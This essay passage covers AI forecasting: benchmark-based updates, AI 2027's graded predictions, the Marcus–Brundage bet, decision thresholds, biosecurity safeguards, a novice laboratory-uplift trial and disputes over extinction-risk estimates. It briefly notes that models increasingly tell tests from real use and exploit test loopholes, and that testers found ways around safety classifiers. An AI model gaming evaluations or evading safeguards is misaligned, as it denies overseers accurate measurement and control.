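Ten years later, hospitals have plenty of AI tools and still want radiologists. Eadicicco (2026), in *This job has become the ultimate case study*, reports that American regulators have approved 1,357 medical devices with AI, 1,041 of them for radiology. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in the field will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, reports that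 radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. However, technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the images.

Besides reading images, radiologists examine patients, write reports and discuss cases with other doctors. Al Bayan's *توقّعوا نهايتهم فارتفعت رواتبهم*, an Arabic article that draws on Fortune's reporting, says Hinton has since explained that he meant one task, not the whole profession. It also says AI made scans faster and cheaper, so doctors ordered more of them and needed more radiologists. If so, a better score on reading scans could be evidence against falling employment, at least until software can do the rest of the job.

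Hinton's case shows that a forecaster can be partly right about an ability and wrong about an occupation. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people remember his remark for having failed. Other forecasts, about AI as a whole, have also been too early. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. He based this mainly on the growth of computing hardware, not on test results. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus describes an investor's offer to raise a bet on Musk's forecast to $10 million.

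### A scenario that ran ahead of events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing how AI systems might take over AI research and become far more capable than people during 2027. In February 2026 the group compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

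They use this figure to stretch the rest of the timeline. The scenario's takeover of research runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moves the takeover to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they averaged within each category before averaging the categories. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, while the estimated speed-up of research from AI was well behind. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph, which contained an error.

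One of the misses was partly due to flaws in the benchmark. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's audit later found flaws that would limit a model to about 84% unless it guessed hidden requirements. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems explain why scores stopped near 80%, because models have collectively solved 87% of the set. But the models may have memorized some of those answers. Either way, a forecast of a score near the top of the scale assumes that the test is sound.

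A scenario has to commit to one course of events, so 65% also doesn't mean that the authors' forecast was wrong by that much. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, says that the scenario's timeline was similar to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. Even if that median had been exactly right, events would have had an even chance of running slower than the scenario.

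By August 2026, the group had added revenue and the measured speed-up of research to the model it uses to forecast dates (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Its forecasts therefore depend less on benchmarks, though revenue has its own problems as a measure of ability.

### When the question is the problem

Between August 2025 and July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus pushed back their median date for the first "weakly general AI" to August 2028. Scores on hard benchmarks rose steeply over the same period. It looks like many of them decided that the scores meant less than they had thought.

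Another possible explanation is that progress on research mathematics does little to settle whether some of the question's conditions have been met. A single system has to pass a Turing test like that of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, and score at least 90% on WinoGrande or a similar test. It must also do well on a school mathematics exam after training on fewer than ten such exams, and learn to explore an old Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, within 100 hours of play. Models passed the WinoGrande threshold years ago, but nobody has held the Loebner contest since 2019, and few companies could show how many school exams their training data contain.

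Forecast dates also slip when time passes without the event. If forecasters see a 30% chance of the event every year, whatever came before, the median wait is always just under two years. After a year without the event, the median date is a year later, though nobody has learned anything about the speed of progress. If the date slips by less than the time that has passed, the expected wait has become shorter.

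The Metaculus date is poor evidence that people had overreacted to benchmarks. A separate question on each condition would show whether forecasters doubted AI systems' ability or only expected trouble with the paperwork.

The wording of a question can also change what a percentage means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would describe progress by 2030 as "rapid", and reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that the expected share of panelists is different from the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

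### From results to dates after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published an unusually explicit update in 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. At the start of that year he had thought very fast progress plausible, for example a 50% time horizon of eight hours by about the time he wrote. It didn't happen. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains how this changed his forecast for AI that can do all AI research without people:

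| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| by the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| by the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

He started from METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days over the longer record. He expected them to double roughly every 170 days from then on. At that rate, it would take about four years for AI systems to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. To get there by the start of 2028, horizons would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. He thought systems would then probably need more than a year to go from such tasks to all of research engineering, and another three to eighteen months to go from engineering to all of AI research, which left little time before 2029.

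The odds in his first forecast fell to about 53% of their earlier value, while those in his second fell only to 82%. The first fell more because only very fast progress could have met the early date. He moved ten percentage points of probability out of the years before 2029, half to the next four years and half to later ones. Steady progress in 2025 also made him more confident that the trend would continue, which he saw as a reason to move the other way.

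We can ask what he must have expected from the opposite result. If he had given very fast progress in 2025 a 20% chance, and nothing else had changed his mind, then

0.25 = 0.2 × x + 0.8 × 0.15

and x, his probability for 2029 after very fast progress, would have been 65%. Had he written down a number like that in January, readers could have checked whether the later cut was the right size.

Progress then sped up. With a doubling time of 170 days, horizons would have grown from GPT-5's level to about eight and a half hours by March 2026, when METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos. One measurement doesn't refute a forecast about a two-year average, but it should have pushed the probabilities back up. The reading list of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes an essay whose writer says in the title that he would "radically" shorten his timelines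 if Mythos had really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. This specifies in advance what evidence would change his forecast and in which direction, but not by how much.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on how many of ten tasks AI systems would be able to do by the end of 2027. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if the systems can do at least eight.

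Four of the tasks are things ordinary adults might do:

- follow a new film and know when to laugh
- understand a new novel beyond its literal text
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two of the tasks need expert skill: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

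Brundage bet $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Those odds are fair if AI has about a 91% chance of managing eight tasks. They are much weaker evidence of Marcus's beliefs than of Brundage's, since Marcus could accept them at any lower probability, and both men warn readers not to infer his views from them. In an early poll on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

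The bet has another year to run. Judges whom both men accept will then decide it, which may take months, and they have wide discretion. They will assess whether a task is feasible at modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. An expensive system built for one task therefore doesn't count, but a task can count even if nobody has built a product that does it.

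Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two tasks, so he needs it to do at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. A reader objected at the time that these go beyond general intelligence, because hardly any people can do them. Marcus could therefore win even if AI did the other seven tasks and had changed most office work by then. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence about the video-game task, but those games are simple grids with a few controls, and the task covers "almost any" game.

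Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not say how much a failure would change either man's view. The payout is the same for seven successes as for none. Those outcomes would be very different as evidence, so the result on each task matters as well as who wins the bet.

### Chollet's criterion

In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC test, François Chollet wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He wrote this well before Astra's success, so ARC Prize already had a standard to apply when it declined to call Astra AGI.

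Under this criterion, passing any one test is not sufficient, though tests are still useful. The criterion also sets no date. One counterexample is enough to show that it hasn't been met. Failed searches for a counterexample can't prove that it has, however many there are, but they are evidence. Suppose that a capable team with a year and a budget would find a counterexample nine times out of ten if one existed. Finding none would then have a likelihood ratio of 10, and would raise a 10% probability that AGI has arrived to 53%.

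For that to work, someone has to say in advance who will search, for how long, and which tasks count. Chollet's wording doesn't settle whether folding laundry should count, for example. It is easy for people, and a critic could cite it for as long as robots are clumsy.

### How to write an update down

The records suggest that, before a test, a forecaster should write down the forecast it bears on, the result being tested for, the date, the test conditions, and the probability they would give the forecast after each outcome. Intermediate results matter most when the forecast is vague or distant. Anthropic, for example, predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt had to make that prediction precise himself before he could give it about a 6% chance. He gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but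 wishes it had named earlier milestones.

Here is how the forecaster from the bookkeeping example might fill in the form:

- **Forecast:** By the end of 2031, at least 20 companies with more than 100 employees will keep their accounts without accounting staff. Present probability: 20%.
- **Result:** An AI system completes a year's accounts for 50 companies, and auditors count those without a serious error.
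- **Date:** By the end of 2027.
- **Conditions:** An outside body runs the test on unpublished records and reports every run. Each system gets one attempt per company, uses only software that customers can buy, and may spend up to $500 per company.

She then estimates how likely each outcome is if her forecast is true and if it is false, and Bayes' rule gives the last column:

| Companies without a serious error | Chance if forecast is true | Chance if forecast is false | New forecast |
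|---|---|---|---|
| 45 or more | 50% | 15% | 45% |
| 30 to 44 | 30% | 25% | 23% |
| fewer than 30 | 20% | 60% | 8% |

She gives these outcomes chances of 22%, 26% and 52%. Weighted by those chances, the new forecasts average 20%, as they should. The middle row covers the kind of outcome that caused trouble for Christiano, who had not allowed a silver medal to change anything. If nobody runs the test, she has no result to update on and should say so.

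A list of hits and misses is hard to interpret unless the predictions came with probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 (48%) as full hits. That would be a good record if the predictions were held with 50% confidence, but a very poor one if they were held with 90%.

Writing down the reasoning behind a forecast also helps. Steinhardt did this in 2022, so he could later check whether scores had risen for the reasons he gave. He had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH but forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and also states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

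### Shortcuts that nobody foresaw

A sceptic may object that a number written in advance is worthless if the system passes by a trick nobody had imagined. The forecaster would then have to either accept an update she no longer believes in or make an excuse after the fact.

A bet's rules can exclude tricks that people already know. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes a bet that allowed no calculators on MATH and counted an olympiad gold only if the problems were clearly not in the training data. The calculator rule mattered in August 2023, when a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH. A reader asked whether this should count. Another replied that forecasters had been told of the restriction in early 2022, and that the reason for it was that a program can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand numbers. But the rule was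 in a comment and might not have been in every version of the question.

A forecaster can assign a probability to unknown shortcuts without describing them. Suppose our forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the accounts test has a shortcut that would guarantee a pass. A pass should then raise her forecast from 20% to only 30%, instead of 45%. She can also say beforehand how an investigation would change her forecast. If examiners show within six months that the system used a shortcut, she will go back to 20%. If they find none, using a search that would catch four out of five such shortcuts, she will go up to 40%.

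Her 25% is a guess, though the history of earlier tests gives her some basis for it. She should also choose examiners who have no forecast of their own to protect, and require evidence that the system used a shortcut, not just that one existed.

Some surprises will fit none of the categories a forecaster wrote down in advance. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs, the blogger decided that the prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. In such cases a forecaster may depart from what she wrote, provided she says what she failed to anticipate. Readers can then see how often she makes exceptions and whether they always favour the view she already held.

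## Acting when a result may or may not matter

A forecaster can wait six months for examiners to look for a shortcut before she changes her forecast again, but an employer, a government or an AI company may have to decide what to do before the examiners finish.

The stakes of a decision determine how much evidence is enough to act on, but they don't make a benchmark result better or worse evidence. The size of a possible loss doesn't change how probable a high score would be with or without real-world progress. Still, people who fear a disaster may treat a high score as proof that it is near, and people who would have to pay for a precaution may treat the same score as noise.

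### The action threshold

Suppose a chain of colleges that trains bookkeepers will lose an amount L if AI takes over bookkeeping within five years. By redesigning its courses now, at a cost c, it could prevent a fraction r of that loss. If p is the probability that AI takes over the work, the expected cost is

- without the redesign: p × L
- with the redesign: c + p × (1 − r) × L

The second is smaller when

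p > c / (rL)

If the redesign costs $1 million and would prevent a fifth of a $100 million loss, the threshold is 1 / (0.2 × 100), or 5%. Suppose a benchmark result doubles the odds. If the chain's forecast was 3%, it rises to about 6%, and the chain should now redesign its courses. If its forecast was 20%, it rises to 33%, a much larger change, but the decision stays the same because the chain should already have started.

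Other precautions have different thresholds. If closing some courses would cost $10 million and prevent a further 40% of the loss, the threshold is 25%, so a move from 20% to 33% does change the decision. Two people may disagree about whether a result matters because they have different decisions to make.

A chain doesn't need a very exact forecast to use the threshold. If the true probability is 6%, the redesign saves $1.2 million on average and costs $1 million, so a chain that forecast 4% and did nothing would lose only $200,000 on average.

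### What the two errors cost

The chain wastes $1 million if it redesigns its courses and AI doesn't take over, but it misses a net saving of $19 million if it does nothing and AI does take over. It should therefore accept up to 19 false alarms to avoid one missed warning. Most precautions taken just above the threshold will turn out to have been unnecessary, so counting the false alarms afterwards doesn't show that the decisions were wrong.

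The main harm from missing a warning is lost time. New courses need teachers and approval, and a redesign delayed by a year might prevent only a tenth of the loss. The threshold for acting would then be 10% instead of 5%, so a precaution that was worth taking at first may no longer be.

A false alarm can do more harm than wasting effort, because precautions against AI often restrict useful systems. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that some scientists worry tighter limits on AI in biology could hold back new medicines. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher, used an AI system to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria, but he says such tools can also serve harmful purposes.

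People may also respond less readily to the next warning. If a false alarm adds a later cost k for this reason, the threshold becomes

(c + k) / (rL + k)

With k at $1 million, the colleges' threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%. The value of k is usually a guess, though.

Warnings can also lose their force when they are correct but nobody responds. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, an essay, argues that AI developers have crossed several "red lines" they were never supposed to cross, and that people only argued about definitions. In the comments, Karl von Wendt, who had written about red lines earlier, defends drawing them anyway, since murders don't make criminal law unnecessary. The essay's author later says that each ignored line makes later ones less useful. Both agree that enforcement is missing. Someone who announces a warning sign should therefore also get a commitment from whoever would have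 to respond to it.

### When to buy a better test

The college chain could also pay for a better test before deciding, such as the trial in which an AI system keeps the accounts of 50 real companies. Suppose the trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not AI is about to take over the work. If the chain's forecast is 20%, a bad result for AI would lower it only to about 6%. The chain would redesign its courses after either result, so the trial is worth nothing to it. If its forecast is 6%, a good result for AI would raise it to 20% and the chain would redesign its courses, while a bad result would lower it to 1.6% and the chain would leave them as they are.

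Starting from 6%, the AI system does well in 23.6% of cases, and in 4.8% of cases it does well and AI then takes over. If the result came immediately, redesigning only after a good result would save 4.8% of $20 million minus 23.6% of $1 million, or $724,000 on average. But suppose the trial takes a year, and waiting that long halves what a redesign can save. Suppose also that half of the redesign's cost goes on developing the courses and half on introducing them. The average savings, before paying for the trial, are then:

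| Plan | Average net saving |
|---|---|
| Redesign now, without a trial | $200,000 |
| Wait for the trial, then redesign if AI does well | $244,000 |
| Develop the courses during the trial, introduce them if AI does well | $342,000 |

The trial is worth at most $44,000 to a chain that waits for the result, but up to $142,000 to one that prepares in the meantime. Buying a better test therefore beats both acting and waiting when the test could move the forecast across the threshold and the result would arrive before the precaution has lost much of its value.

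### Precautions against biological weapons

AI companies faced a decision of this kind in 2025. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), but nobody knew whether such a model could help novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models. The company's rules required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 was such a model. It could not rule this out, because Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on related tests and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model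 they had tried.

The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened its security against theft of the model and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On one biology test, the system answered four questions out of ten, compared with 1.5 for o3, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. OpenAI then applied the same safeguards to GPT-5. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised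 the company for acting without definitive evidence.

No test can rule out every danger, so a company's inability to rule one out is not enough to justify a precaution. The precaution's cost c and its effect matter too. Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers would block some legitimate requests and add a moderate computing cost, but it expected these mistaken blocks to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It also said it might withdraw the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. All this kept c fairly low.

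The fraction r of the harm that the safeguards would prevent is much less certain. Testers found a few ways around Anthropic's classifiers, which the company says it knows how to block. An attacker could also switch to a model with weaker protection. In April 2026, an expert quoted by SFist compared chatbots' current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence".

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers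 switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from reducing novices' chances by three-quarters to making them more than two and a half times as high.

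Other measures looked better for the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the group with models. The researchers also analyzed all the tasks together, which they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

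So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. The trial therefore had a 64% chance of finding no significant effect if the models doubled the odds, compared with about 95% if they had no effect. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should now put the probability of a doubling at about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22%.

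This calculation uses only the fact that the difference wasn't significant. The exact success counts are stronger evidence against a large benefit, and the progress through individual steps is some evidence for a modest one.

### Whether the precaution was a mistake

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to forecast the result before seeing it. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to succeed without language models and 27% with them. The virologists' medians were 30% and 40%, further from the actual results than the other two groups' medians.

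If informed people expected the models to more than double novices' success rate, a company that took a limited, reversible precaution before the trial was acting reasonably on the evidence it had. The trial also didn't show that the precaution was unnecessary, because an increase of that size is still within its margin of error.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

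Suppose a precaution would prevent one in a hundred such outbreaks, and count each outbreak as a $1 trillion loss. By the threshold formula, the precaution was worth up to $30 million for that year before the trial and up to $20 million after it. The trial should have changed the decision only if the precaution cost between $20 million and $30 million. Whether the safeguards of 2025 cost that much depends largely on how much useful research they blocked.

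The disagreement among forecasters made a far bigger difference. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, so the same precaution would be worth $500,000 at the bottom of that range and $100 million at the top.

### What the trial says about later models

The trial tested models available in the summer of 2025, and four new leading models came out while it was running. How far its results apply to later models depends on why the novices failed. If they mainly lacked practical skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination, better answers from a chatbot may not help them much. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which supports this explanation.

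But the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the DNA task they frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that wrong advice was common, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Developers can probably reduce such errors, so the trial is less reassuring about later models than it would be if a lack of practical skill had been the only obstacle.

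Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer tools built for biology make fewer mistakes of this kind, and people may get better at using models. In the trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But the trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which someone working alone would first have to obtain. Being able to make a pathogen also doesn't imply wanting to use it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the few people who want to carry out such an attack rarely have the expertise. AI could make that combination of intent and expertise more common, but a trial with volunteers can't measure by how much.

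Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only slow change. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak would rise to 0.7%, and the precaution in the example would be worth up to $70 million.

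The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. A few trials a year would use only a small part of that. Time and staff are harder to find, since the first trial occupied four people for more than a year. METR's post proposes about two trials a year, with benchmark tests of each new model in between.

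METR's proposal depends on companies being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release. It doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because nobody can recall them. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, since the recent classifiers probably took months to develop. The same plan worked best for the colleges, which developed new courses during the trial and introduced them only if the result justified them.

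### The dispute over acting early

Governments face similar decisions about laws, which are harder to withdraw than a company's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may entrench useless or even harmful measures, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which does not recommend any particular policy.

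The report also describes how high scores often overstate a system's usefulness in practice. But tests can also miss a dangerous ability, because models have become better at telling a test from real use and at finding loopholes in tests. A government therefore can't correct for bad tests by always being more cautious, or always less cautious, than the scores warrant.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, object to basing policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways to justify such an estimate. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from earlier accidents, but human extinction by AI has no comparable precedents. Astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from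 asteroids, but no comparably good theory covers AI. The third way is personal judgement, but people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, a quarter of the AI experts gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of at least 12%, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is always right except that she never gives a probability below 1%. She would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand, but detecting this with the logarithmic scoring rule would take about a hundred million forecasts. They also argue that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of guesses that reasonable people can reject.

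With c = 1 and r = 0.2, the threshold formula gives 5% for a loss of 100 but 0.0005% for a loss of a million. If someone counts extinction as a large enough loss, almost any guess at the probability will justify almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe.

Their objection is weaker against the biological safeguards. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, and researchers can measure whether novices succeed in a laboratory. Past outbreaks also give forecasters some precedents. But the estimates of a large outbreak that Parry and colleagues collected varied 200-fold even within the middle half, so part of the objection still applies.

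Molly Hickman of Metaculus argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities can be useful for policy even when the event is rare or unique. According to a summary of her essay, probabilities let people check who has predicted AI progress well, and they complement scenarios and other tools. Such checks work for milestones, but they don't address the point about the forecaster who never goes below 1%.

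Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The other benefits of such a policy at least match its harms, so c in the formula is zero or less and no probability is needed. A reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, replied that the risk could also be high, so policies should be good enough for that case too. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. It is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk.

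Another reader pointed out that the probability of a disaster is not enough to choose a policy. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but they would still need to deflect it. A government needs to know how likely the harm is without the precaution, which estimates of extinction risk seldom specify, and how much of the harm the precaution would prevent, which they don't include.

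Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, concedes that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but argues that policymakers can ask experts for more than a probability. One option is to work out how high the probability must be to justify a precaution, then ask experts only whether it is higher than that. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, three-quarters of the forecasters gave estimates high enough to justify spending $500,000 on a precaution that would prevent one large outbreak in a hundred. Three-quarters also gave estimates too low to justify spending more than $100 million on it. A government could decide both cases without agreeing on a probability, and would need a better estimate only if the precaution cost between $500,000 and $100 million.
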